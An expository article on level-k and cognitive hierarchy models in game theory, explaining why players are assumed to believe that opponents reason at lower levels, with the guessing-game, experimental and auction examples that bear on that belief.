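# Naivety in level-k models: the belief that opponents reason at strictly lower levels

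## What is a level-k player?

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose, level-k models describe people who think only a limited number of steps about one another. A person at level 1 chooses as if her opponents did not think strategically at all, a person at level 2 chooses as if her opponents were at level 1, and so on upward. Economists use the models mainly for games that people face for the first time. Every player in such a model, whatever her level, is certain that each of her opponents reasons fewer steps than she does. This belief, called naivety here, is often false.

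### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Each member of a group writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The number a player should write depends on her belief, meaning the probabilities she assigns to what others might do. If she expects an average of 60, she should write about 40, and if she expects 45, she should write about 30. A best response to a belief is an action that gives the player the highest expected payoff given that belief.

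A best response can still be a poor choice if the belief behind it is wrong. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so every player's belief about play is correct. For this reason, the survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) recommends reading Nash equilibrium as an "equilibrium in beliefs".

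In the guessing game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to write 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. Suppose the highest number anyone writes is positive. Two thirds of the average lies below it, so the person who wrote it would improve her chances by writing something smaller. Repeated elimination also leads to 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, then none above 29.6, and so on without end. Each round requires one more layer of confidence that the others are following the argument.

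Level-k reasoning starts from a different place and stops early. Its starting point, level 0, is a non-strategic choice, usually a number picked at random with all numbers equally likely, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player believes that the others are at level 0, so she writes two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to write 33.3 and therefore writes 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8 and level 4 gives 9.9. In general a level-k player writes 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows but does not reach it at any finite level. (These figures leave out a small correction, since a player's own number also enters the average. In a group of 15 the exact level-1 answer is about 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that people tried to work it out.)

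### Origins

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the underlying problem with a scene from Sherlock Holmes that *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) quotes at length. Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, pursued by his enemy Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to take a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped there too. Holmes would then have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would have changed his plan again. The reasoning never settles, because any fixed choice by one man gives the other a reason to switch.

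Morgenstern and John von Neumann later solved the puzzle by having both men choose at random with set probabilities. According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, their 1944 book put Holmes's chance of dying at 48 percent as his train left the station. But Morgenstern had also noticed that real people do not follow such chains of reasoning very far. In 1935 he remarked that the chain of surmised reactions "breaks off comparatively soon", a line Liu and Ziegler (2025) use as the epigraph to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*.

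The other famous example is from 1936, when John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference wins. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and tries to predict what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes called this the "third degree" and thought that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Economists call guessing games "beauty contests" after this passage.

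Formal models backed by data appeared in the 1990s. *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) studied subjects playing a series of symmetric two-player games with three actions per player. Subjects received no feedback between games, so they could not learn from results. According to Crawford and colleagues, 35 of the 40 subjects fitted a single type with a probability of at least 0.90: 18 at level 2, 8 at level 1, and 9 playing the equilibrium with some errors. *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) reported a similar experiment with a longer list of types. It classed only one subject at level 2 and put 17 into a new "worldly" type, who best responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits the data. The two sets of results show how much a subject's estimated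 level can depend on which types the analyst allows.

### Nagel's experiment

Rosemarie Nagel learned of the guessing game in a course taught by the economist Roger Guesnerie, who used it as a demonstration. Her experiment gave the classic version of the model its usual form. She ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people each, who sat far apart in a large classroom and could not talk. The target was half the average in three sessions, two thirds of the average in four (67 people in all), and four thirds of the average in three. Each group played four rounds. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13, and everyone received 5 marks for turning up. Choices moved toward equilibrium in later rounds, but only the first round shows how people reason before they have any evidence about one another.

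In the two-thirds sessions the average first guess was 36.7. Nobody in these sessions or in the one-half sessions wrote 0, and only 6 percent wrote a number below 10. To test whether the guesses clustered near the numbers predicted for each level, Nagel drew a band around each prediction: 45 to 50 for level 0, 30 to 37 for level 1, 20 to 25 for level 2 and 13 to 16 for level 3. Almost half of the guesses fell into the bands for levels 1 and 2, with few in the gap between them. Only 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or higher. The bands contained significantly more guesses than they would have if people had guessed at random. The average guess also changed with the target, to 27.1 for one half and 60.1 for four thirds, which would be unlikely if people were simply writing down any number.

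The best guess in the two-thirds sessions would have been about 25. That lies within the level-2 band, where about a quarter of the guesses fell. Many people therefore guessed far from the equilibrium but close to the best response to their group.

Clusters of this kind are weaker evidence of how people reason than they look. A person who does one round of elimination discards everything above 66.7. If she then treats the remaining numbers as equally likely, she expects an average of 33.3 and writes 22.2, exactly like a level-2 player. Crawford and colleagues stress that Nagel's data cannot separate the two procedures. Two of them, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, had earlier run an experiment that could. Their subjects played 16 two-person guessing games with varying ranges and targets, so that different rules led to clearly different series of guesses. Of 88 subjects, 43 matched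 the exact predictions of one rule in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. The results favoured repeated best responses over elimination. The other 45 subjects followed no rule as closely, so their levels are less certain.

### The classic model and the cognitive hierarchy

In the classic level-k model, a level-k player believes that every opponent is exactly level k−1. In Schipper and Zhou's definition, the analyst first fixes what level-1 players believe about their opponents' actions, and the level-1 actions are the best responses to that belief. For each higher k, the level-k actions are the best responses to any belief that gives probability 1 to the opponents' level k−1 actions. A level can have more than one action because several may tie for best.

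Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a less rigid belief. Write f(h) for the true share of people at level h. A level-k player in their model has the relative proportions of the lower levels right, but she leaves out everyone at her own level or above and scales up the rest until they sum to 1:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h = 0, 1, …, k−1

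A level-k player assigns probability gₖ(h) to an opponent being at level h, with gₖ(h) = 0 for every h ≥ k. The classic model sets gₖ(k−1) = 1.

Camerer and colleagues model the true shares of players at each level with the Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, whose only parameter, τ, is the average level in the population. The ratio of f(k) to f(k−1) is then τ/k, so as k rises, level-k players become rarer relative to those one level below. Their median estimate of τ over 24 sets of guessing-game data is 1.61, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for many other games.

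If τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent are at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. The table extends this calculation to higher levels.

| Player's level | Classic model: belief about the others | Guess | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5): belief about the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all level 0 | 33.3 | all level 0 | 33.3 |
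| 2 | all level 1 | 22.2 | 40% level 0, 60% level 1 | 26.7 |
| 3 | all level 2 | 14.8 | 28% level 0, 41% level 1, 31% level 2 | 23.9 |
| 4 | all level 3 | 9.9 | 24% level 0, 36% level 1, 27% level 2, 13% level 3 | 22.8 |

The classic guesses keep falling toward 0, but the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off near 22 because even a very sophisticated player still allows for the people who choose at random.

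Despite that difference, a player in either model assigns probability 0 to opponents who reason at her own level or higher, so a level-k player believes that everyone else is at level k−1 or lower. Camerer and colleagues attribute this belief to overconfidence and limited working memory.

The word "level" is ambiguous, as Liu and Ziegler point out. It may refer to the largest number of steps a player is able to carry out, or only to her belief that nobody else goes beyond k−1, in which case she could think further but sees no use in it. A player could guess 22 for either reason.

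### Does anyone play at level 0?

In the classic model, nobody has to play at level 0. A level-1 player believes that her opponents choose at random, a level-2 player believes that her opponents believe this, and so on. Schipper and Zhou therefore treat level 0 only as the belief of level-1 players. This is consistent with most estimates, which Crawford and colleagues report put the share of level-0 players at zero or close to it. They also report that in the experiment with 88 subjects, random choice could account for at most 11 percent of them.

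The cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, always places some people at level 0, because its levels follow a Poisson distribution. With τ = 1.5, the share is 22 percent. The model includes these random players partly to account for choices that no higher level would make, so the figure is not a good estimate of how many people really pick at random.

Researchers usually assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, but in games where players send each other messages, they often assume that a level-0 sender tells the truth. Assumptions about level 0 deserve some suspicion because the model's predictions depend heavily on them. Schipper and Zhou prove that any action which survives repeated removal of actions that are never a best response can be a level-1 choice, given a suitable belief about level 0. An analyst who picks that belief after seeing the data can therefore explain almost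 anything, so Schipper and Zhou urge experimenters to fix it beforehand.

### Games with several moves

In the guessing game, everyone chooses at once. When players move in turn, game theorists use the extensive form, a tree of moves that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. In the example below, Ann moves first, and the two numbers at the end of each path are Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

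```
Ann
├─ Out ......................... 1, 1
├─ Top ───── Ben* ─┬─ Left ..... 3, 1
│                  └─ Right .... 0, 0
└─ Bottom ── Ben* ─┬─ Left ..... 0, 0
                   └─ Right .... 1, 3
```

If Ann chooses Out, the game ends. Otherwise Ben chooses Left or Right, knowing that Ann did not choose Out but not whether she chose Top or Bottom. The two points marked with a star form a single information set, a set of histories that the player who moves cannot tell apart.

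Ben learns something about Ann when he is asked to move. He can update his beliefs with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have produced the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose Ben is the level-2 player from the table, who thinks Ann is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6. A level-0 Ann picks each of her three actions with equal chance, so Ben gets to move two times out of three. A level-1 Ann expects Ben to choose at random. Her average payoff is then 1.5 from Top, 0.5 from Bottom and 1 from Out, so she always chooses Top and Ben always gets to move. When Ben gets to move, the probability that Ann is at level 1 therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3), or about 0.69.

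If Ann's payoff from Out is raised to 2, a level-1 Ann would take it, so a classic level-2 Ben, who is certain that she is at level 1, would expect never to move. If she gives him a move anyway, he cannot use Bayes' rule to update his belief, because he gave that event probability zero. A Ben with cognitive hierarchy beliefs can update, because he gives some probability to level 0, and a random player might do anything. He concludes that Ann is at level 0. He cannot conclude in either model that she reasons as far as he does. Schipper and Zhou observe that any level a player infers for an opponent during play must be below her own.

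## Why must a level-k player believe that others reason less?

Schipper and Zhou call the belief "a form of naiveté" and count it as a defining feature of level-k thinking. Economists defend it on three grounds: the model becomes circular without it, people cannot follow reasoning longer than their own, and people overrate themselves. The circularity argument is the most convincing, but it only justifies an analyst's choice to write the model this way and is not evidence that real players hold the belief.

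### Circularity

An analyst works out what players at each level do from what players at lower levels do, starting at level 0. If level-2 players expected to face other level-2 players, the analyst would already need to know what level-2 players do in order to work it out.

If a player in the guessing game thinks that everyone else reasons exactly as she does, she expects them to choose the same number x that she chooses. The average will be x and her best response is two thirds of that, so x = (2/3)x. The only solution is 0, the Nash equilibrium that economists designed level-k models to avoid. She also chooses 0 if she expects opponents of a higher level. Suppose level-2 players expect to meet level 3, while level-3 players, as usual, expect to meet level 2. Then x₂ = (2/3)x₃ and x₃ = (2/3)x₂, so x₂ = (4/9)x₂, and both numbers are 0.

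A player who suspects that some of the others reason as she does need not choose 0. Suppose she thinks that half of the others choose at random, with an average of 50, and half reason as she does. Her number then satisfies x = (2/3)(0.5 × 50 + 0.5x), which gives 25. This is a sensible guess, close to the best one in Nagel's two-thirds sessions. But the analyst can find it only by solving an equation with the player's choice on both sides. The solution is a fixed point, a value that the calculation returns unchanged.

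The guessing game has exactly one fixed point for any belief of this kind, but other games can have several. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and expect each other to think alike can both keep left or both keep right, so the expectation does not tell either of them what to do. In still other games, a fixed point exists only if the players choose at random. Schipper and Zhou give an example in which Ann picks a row and Ben a column at the same time, with Ann's payoff listed first:

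| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If level 0 picks either action with equal chance, Ann's choices at levels 1 to 4 are Top, Bottom, Bottom and Top, and Ben's are Right, Right, Left and Left. At level 5 both return to their level-1 choices. At every level, one of the two would switch if they learned that the other was at the same level. At level 1, for instance, Ann loses 1 by playing Top against Right, whereas Bottom would earn her 1. The regress that Morgenstern saw in Holmes and Moriarty therefore continues at each higher level, and it stops only because each player assumes that the other reasons one level lower. If Ann and Ben regarded each other as equals, the only consistent solution would be the equilibrium, in which Ann plays Top with probability 2/5 and Ben plays Left with probability 2/5.

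The game theorist Reinhard Selten thought that people do not solve such equations. "Boundedly rational strategic reasoning seems to avoid circular concepts", he wrote in 1998, as quoted by Crawford and colleagues. In his view, a person with limited reasoning ability follows a procedure that leads directly to an answer. Crawford and colleagues add that people who learn from experience may still reach an outcome that an analyst can describe only with a fixed point, even if nobody reasoned that way.

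Camerer and colleagues considered a version of the cognitive hierarchy in which level-k players know that there are other level-k players. They decided against it because it needs a fixed point at every level and makes beliefs agree with choices within each level, which brings back part of the equilibrium assumption. It also fitted the choices in five data sets less well. This last result is weak evidence about what people believe, since the same paper reports that the classic model, with its very different beliefs, fits about as well as the cognitive hierarchy. (Some later models accept the fixed point.)

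The belief is also partly a matter of naming, because the classic model defines a player's level by the opponents she responds to. Suppose a player reasons as far as 22.2, realises that many others will too, and so writes 14.8. An analyst using the model would class her as a level-3 player who believes everyone else is at level 2, not as a level-2 player who recognises her equals. No guess of hers can therefore show that she has recognised an equal.

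### Limits on what a player can simulate

Camerer and colleagues give separate explanations for why players overlook people above their own level and people at it. They attribute overlooking higher-level players to limits of the brain, such as working memory, and add that the brain "does not always understand its own limits". They cite an experiment by Devetag and Warglien, who measured how many digits people could remember from a long string. People who remembered more digits were somewhat more likely to eliminate dominated strategies (those that do worse than some alternative) over repeated rounds.

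A limit on reasoning steps seems to explain why a level-k player believes that her opponents reason at level k−1 or lower. A player who can manage three rounds of best response works out 33.3, then 22.2, then 14.8. Responding to a level-3 opponent would take a fourth round, so the most advanced opponent she can respond to is at level 2.

A player whose own reasoning is limited can still believe that her opponent reasons further than she does. A weak chess player may know from her opponent's rating, or from losing ten games in a row to him, that he sees further ahead. She cannot predict his moves, since if she could she would play as well as he does, but it would be odd for her to conclude that he must be the weaker player. Level-k models cannot represent her, because in them a belief about how far an opponent reasons always comes with a prediction of what he will do.

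A player who thinks that her opponents can reason to a higher level than she can has no obvious choice in the guessing game. She might treat them as unpredictable, regard all numbers as equally likely and write 33.3. An analyst would then put her at level 1 and infer that she believes the others do not think at all. Or she might have a vague idea that clever people choose low numbers and write 7, which an analyst would read as level 5. Either reading would get her beliefs about the others wrong. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) designed an experiment to identify players whose beliefs fall outside the level-k hierarchy, including players like her.

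Limited computation is an even weaker reason for a player to believe that nobody else reasons at her own level. A player who has calculated 14.8 already knows what someone exactly like her would write. She may lack the energy or skill to take another step, but that gives her no reason to be certain that nobody else got as far.

### Overconfidence

According to Camerer and colleagues, an overconfident player fails to notice that some of the others have thought just as far as she has. They mention evidence of "persistent overconfidence about relative skill in many domains", citing a 1999 paper by Camerer and Dan Lovallo. The explanation is meant to cover real markets as well as laboratory games. In the stock market, they write, some players wrongly believe that the other participants are thinking less than they are.

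Overconfidence makes the belief that others reason less more plausible, but the model needs a much stronger belief than the evidence supports. A driver who wrongly places herself in the top tenth still accepts that one driver in ten is about as good as she is, whereas a level-k player gives no weight to the possibility that anyone else reasons at her level. In the cognitive hierarchy model, she also knows the relative numbers of people at every level below her own and overlooks only those at her level or above, whereas one would expect an overconfident person to underrate all opponents.

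A player may also have good reasons to expect little of her opponents. A lecturer who plays the guessing game with first-year students can reasonably expect an average well above 0. In a footnote that Liu and Ziegler quote, Crawford and colleagues suggest that people stop at low levels "mainly because they believe others will not go higher", and not because of cognitive limitations. On this view, a player's level describes what she believes about her opponents' reasoning.

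### Players who could reason without limit

Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, turned this view into a formal model, which Liu and Ziegler then extended. Each player has a label (0, 1, 2 and so on) that restricts only what she may believe about others, not how well she can think. She must be certain that every opponent has a lower label than her own, and she must expect any opponent with label 0 to follow the level-0 rule the analyst has chosen, such as picking at random.

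Every player in the model is rational, meaning that she best responds to her belief. Every player is also certain that the others are rational, certain that they are certain of it, and so on without end. The same goes for the two conditions on beliefs. A rational player would not normally choose at random, as label-0 players do, so Liu and Ziegler give label-0 players a payoff of 0 whatever happens. Such a player is indifferent between all actions, so any choice is rational.

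Although these players can reason forever, a player with label k behaves as if she stopped after at most k steps. A label-1 player can only believe that her opponent follows the level-0 rule, so one step determines what she may do. A label-2 player considers only labels 0 and 1, so one step determines what label 1 may do and a second determines what she may do. The same reasoning applies to higher labels, so steps beyond k don't change what a label-k player may do.

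A player's level is only an upper bound on the number of reasoning steps she needs. Liu's example is the two-player guessing game, in which the lower number always wins because it is closer to two thirds of the average. Any player who allows for some chance that her opponent chooses at random does best by choosing 0, and she can see this in one step whether her level is 1 or 50.

In almost all games, Liu's players make the same choices as players in the cognitive hierarchy model, so Liu concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether someone has an endless chain of beliefs or a short one. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta write in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2026) that recent experiments often point to beliefs rather than binding cognitive limits, though they add that nobody yet fully understands how general this is.

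The labels show that a belief about others can be enough to produce short reasoning, but they do not explain why anyone would hold that belief, and in one respect they make it more puzzling. Suppose Ann has label 3 and thinks Ben has label 2. She knows Ben is certain that her label is 0 or 1, and that he is wrong. She also knows that everyone with a label above 0 is certain of being ahead of everyone else. Yet it never occurs to her that she might be making the same mistake as Ben. Her beliefs are consistent, but it is hard to believe that a player who can reflect without limit would overlook this possibility.

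### What the belief predicts on its own

Liu and Ziegler call what follows from rationality and the two conditions alone *downward rationalizability*. An action is downward rationalizable for a label if a player with that label could choose it after any amount of reasoning. She may hold any belief about how her opponents are spread over the lower labels, so the classic model and the cognitive hierarchy model are special cases.

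Their main example is a game in which Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Suppose that at level 0 Ann plays Bottom and Ben plays Right. With label 1, Ann expects Right and plays Bottom, while Ben expects Bottom and plays Centre. With label 2, Ann may expect Right, Centre or any mixture of them, so she can play either Bottom or Middle. Ben with label 2 can still expect only Bottom, so he plays Centre, and Ann with label 3 therefore has the same options as with label 2. Ben with label 3 can expect Middle, and his best response to it is Left. Ann with label 4 can therefore expect Left, which makes Top possible for her.

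The set of possible actions can only grow as a player's label rises, because a player with a higher label can hold every belief that a player with a lower label can. In ordinary reasoning about rationality, by contrast, each further step rules out more actions.

Liu and Ziegler then ask what an analyst can predict without knowing the level-0 rule. The answer is very little. Across all level-0 rules, the actions that downward rationalizability allows are exactly those that are a best response to some belief, and this is true for every label above 0, however high. The proof is short. Take any action that some belief justifies, and let level 0 play in the way that belief describes. Label 1 will then choose the action. So may every higher label, since nothing prevents a label-10 player from thinking that all her opponents have label 0. Conversely, a rational player never chooses an action that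 no belief justifies. (The July 2025 version of the paper numbers this result Theorem 1 and the two results on orders of reasoning below Theorems 2 and 3. In the October version they are Proposition 3 and Theorems 1 and 2.)

In the example, the result rules out only Right, which always earns Ben 0. In the guessing game, where a player writes two thirds of the average she expects, it allows every number from 0 to 66.7. An analyst can obtain a guess of 60, for instance, by assuming that level-0 players write 90. Certainty that others reason less therefore adds nothing to the predictions of rationality alone. The precise predictions of the classic model and the cognitive hierarchy come from their other assumptions, which fix what level 0 does and how opponents are distributed over the lower levels. Liu and Ziegler describe the finding as essentially "an impossibility result for experimentalists".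 They also see a use for it in market design, where it favours simple rules that work as long as participants are rational, whatever they think of one another.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026), tests a stricter version of the belief, in which players above level 1 respond only to lower levels from 1 upward, leaving out level 0. It compares the result with rationalizability, which involves no level 0 and keeps the actions that survive repeated removal of those that are never a best response. In any two-player game with fewer than nine actions in total, every rationalizable action remains possible at some level above 1 under some level-0 rule. The smallest exception has five actions for one player and four for the other, and two of its rationalizable actions never appear above level 1. A player would choose either of them only if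 she thought that two particular actions of her opponent were both possible, and the chain of best responses never includes both, whatever the level-0 rule. So in small games, even the stricter belief rules out no more actions than rationalizability does unless the analyst also fixes the level-0 rule or the exact levels that players expect to meet.

### How much reasoning a label needs

Liu and Ziegler distinguish a player's label k from her order of reasoning n, the number of steps she has taken in thinking about rationality. At order 1 she is rational. At order 2 she is also certain that her opponent is rational. At order 3 she is certain that he is certain that she is rational, and so on. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, they argue that experimenters who report a distribution of "levels" conflate k and n.

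For the classic model, they add the condition that a label-k player is certain that her opponent has label k−1. If she reasons to order k or beyond, she makes the classic level-k choice. If she stops at some order n below k, her possible choices are exactly the actions that survive n rounds of elimination, and the level-0 rule does not affect them. The table shows Ann's possible choices in the game above, with the same level-0 rule.

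| Ann's label | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |
| 2 | any | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 3 | any | Top or Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 4 or higher | any | Top or Middle | Top or Middle | Top |

In the bottom row, Ann believes that Ben has label 3 or higher. At order 1 she has not yet considered what such a Ben would do, so she may expect anything and choose anything. At order 2 she sees that a rational Ben will not play Right, so she has no reason to play Bottom. At order 3 she is also certain that Ben believes she is rational. He may still play either Left or Centre, because each of her three actions is a best response to some belief. At order 4 she is certain that Ben knows she has ruled out Right and therefore no longer expects her to play Bottom. He then has no reason to play Centre, so he will play Left,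 and she plays Top. By then, elimination has left a single outcome, so for labels of 4 and above the level-0 rule makes no difference at any order.

If Ann plays Middle, an observer can't tell whether she has label 2 and has reasoned as far as she needs to, or has a higher label and stopped early. In the same table, a player with a genuine cognitive limit is one who cannot move beyond a certain column.

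Similarly, in the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who reasons to order k or beyond makes the choices that Camerer and colleagues predict for level k. If she stops earlier, her possible choices can differ from those that elimination leaves, because she always gives some weight to level-0 opponents, and reasoning about rationality cannot rule out any of their actions. Liu and Ziegler found a game in which this happens at every order above the lowest, and no label in that game leads to choices that fit ordinary reasoning about rationality.

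### Level-k reasoning and reasoning about rationality

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) had already shown, without using labels, that the two kinds of reasoning can differ, in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*. In their example, two players each pick a whole number, say from 1 to 10. A player gets a payoff of 1 if her number is exactly one below her opponent's, or if both pick 1. Otherwise she gets nothing, so a player who picks 10 can never win.

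Suppose that level 0 picks 5. Level 1 then picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2 and level 4 picks 1. An analyst who sees a player pick 4 will put her at level 1, but she may have thought much further. She could pick 4 because she expects a 5 from an opponent who expects a 6, and so on up to a 9 from someone who expects a 10. Each choice from 4 to 9 is rational given the belief behind it, but the 10 is not. Her 4 is therefore equally consistent with six orders of reasoning about rationality and with only one, if she had a hunch that her opponent would pick 5.

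Brandenburger and colleagues prove that fixing a level-0 rule does not narrow down the actions consistent with m orders of reasoning about rationality. When they allow every chain of beliefs compatible with the rule, the consistent actions are exactly those that survive m rounds of elimination, the same as with no level-0 rule. The rule has no effect because the chains include players at very high levels. A level-20 player who reasons through three orders never reaches level 0, where the rule applies. Considering only level-k players who reason through exactly k orders recovers the level-k choices, but it assumes the link between level and reasoning that the data were supposed to reveal.

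A player's choice shows at most how far her reasoning about rationality could have gone, and in the guessing game even this maximum differs from her level. Successive rounds of elimination lower the highest remaining guess to 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, so a level-1 guess of 33.3 survives two rounds and a level-2 guess of 22.2 survives three. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that the distribution of levels in experiments like Nagel's does not show how far people reason about one another's rationality.

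Brandenburger and colleagues would also describe a level-1 player differently from Liu and Ziegler. In the three-by-three game, a level-1 Ann plays Bottom because she expects Ben to play Right, which always earns him 0. For Brandenburger and colleagues, her choice shows that she does not believe Ben is rational. In Liu and Ziegler's model, she may be certain that he is rational and may reason about him without limit, because a Ben with label 0 gains nothing from any action and so has no reason to avoid Right. The two accounts disagree about whether a level-0 opponent is irrational or only indifferent, but Ann plays Bottom in both.

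## How wrong is a level-k player in a single simultaneous game?

Whenever two level-k players meet, at least one of them is wrong about the other's level. If they are at the same level, both are wrong, because each believes the other reasons at a lower level. If they are at different levels, the lower-level player is wrong for the same reason.

### The people she leaves out

The share of the population that a player overlooks depends on the distribution of levels. The table again uses a Poisson distribution with an average level of 1.5. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the error is the share of people at the player's own level or above. In the classic model, it is the share of people not exactly one level below her.

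| Level | Share of the population | Cognitive hierarchy: share she believes does not exist | Classic model: share she is wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 33.5% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19% | 75% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 7% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2% | 95% |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the error shrinks with each level. A level-3 player overlooks everyone a level-2 player does, except the people at level 2. The shares of players at all levels sum to 1, so the share at or above a given level approaches 0 as that level rises, whatever the distribution.

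A player in the classic level-k model assumes that all her opponents reason exactly one level below her. Her error is smallest at level 2, because level 1 is the most common level here, but even then she is wrong about two people in three. At higher levels, the opponents she expects become increasingly rare, and her error rate approaches 100 percent.

Few people reach the levels at which the cognitive hierarchy error is small. If someone at level 1 or above meets a random member of this population, there is a 51 percent chance that she had ruled out his level. If nobody really plays at level 0, as most estimates suggest, a level-1 player is wrong about everyone she meets.

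### From wrong beliefs to wrong guesses

A player can be wrong about many people and still predict their average choice quite well. When a large group with the same spread of levels plays the guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, the average guess is 33.5 and the winning number is 22.3 if everyone follows the cognitive hierarchy model. If everyone follows the classic model, the average guess is 30.3 and the winning number is 20.2.

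| Level | Cognitive hierarchy: average she expects | Her guess minus the winning number | Classic model: average she expects | Her guess minus the winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +11.0 | 50 | +13.1 |
| 2 | 40 | +4.3 | 33.3 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 35.9 | +1.6 | 22.2 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 34.3 | +0.5 | 14.8 | −10.3 |

The level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy overlooks 44 percent of the group but misses the winning number by only 4.3, because the people she overlooks choose numbers fairly close to her own. The classic level-2 player misses by even less, although her beliefs about individuals are worse. Her two mistakes partly cancel out because she ignores both the random players, whose numbers are higher than she expects, and the people at level 2 and above, whose numbers are lower.

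From level 3 upward, the classic player guesses too low because she overestimates her opponents, even though she is certain that they all reason less than she does. A level-3 player, for example, expects everyone else to be at level 2, when more than half of them are at level 0 or 1.

It does if everyone is at the same level. Suppose that the whole group is at level 2. Each member expects an average of 33.3 and writes 22.2, so the average is 22.2 and the winning number is 14.8. Everyone has overestimated the average by half, and for the same reason. They all tie, and anyone who had foreseen this could have won alone by writing 14.8. The same thing happens at every other level, where the expected average is always 1.5 times the true one. Nobody can notice the mistake before the result is announced, whereas in a game with several moves an unexpected move may reveal it while there are still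 choices to make. (This group can exist only in the classic model. In the cognitive hierarchy, as Mohlin (2009) points out in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, a level-2 player's belief is undefined if nobody is at level 0 or 1, because it depends on their relative numbers.)

### When a higher level loses

A player at too high a level errs in a predictable direction in the guessing game, but such a player may do no better than a beginner in Schipper and Zhou's two-by-two game, where Ann's and Ben's choices repeat every four levels. The table gives Ann's payoff for each pairing in the classic model.

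| | Ben at level 1 (Right) | Ben at level 2 (Right) | Ben at level 3 (Left) | Ben at level 4 (Left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann at level 1 (Top)** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann at level 2 (Bottom)** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Ann at level 3 (Bottom)** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Ann at level 4 (Top)** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

At level 4, Ann expects Ben to be at level 3 and play Left, so she plays Top and hopes to win 2. If Ben is actually at level 1, he plays Right, so she loses 1 and he wins 2. Ann would have beaten him if she had been at level 2.

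Ann makes the same choice at level 4 as at level 1, despite three more steps of reasoning. Suppose she faces a Ben drawn from the Poisson population above. He plays Right 71 percent of the time, so Ann's average payoff is 0.43 at levels 2 and 3 and −0.14 at levels 1 and 4. Schipper and Zhou call the cycle undesirable from a strategic point of view.

The cycle depends on the classic player's assumption that the opponent is at one particular level. With cognitive hierarchy beliefs and the same population, Ben plays Right at every level above 0, and Ann plays Bottom at every level from 2 upward. However high his level, Ben takes into account the many Anns at levels 0 and 1, so he gives Top a probability of at least 45 percent, and Right is his better choice whenever that probability is above 40 percent. With these beliefs, a level-4 Ann beats a level-1 Ben.

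### Bidding in auctions

Auctions are the best-known economic application of these errors. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit their bids without seeing one another's. The highest bidder wins and pays her own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose the prize is the right to drill for oil, which is worth the same to everyone, and each bidder has only a private estimate of its value. The winner is then likely to be someone who overestimated it. A bidder who doesn't allow for this will tend to pay too much, a mistake known as the winner's curse.

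*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) derives the winner's curse from level-1 bidders' beliefs. A level-1 bidder thinks that the others bid at random. Random bids contain no information about the oil, so she sees no reason to lower her estimate if she wins. A level-2 bidder expects level-1 rivals, whose bids reflect their estimates. But she expects them to bid too much, so she thinks she can win only if their estimates are very low, and she corrects for the curse more than she should.

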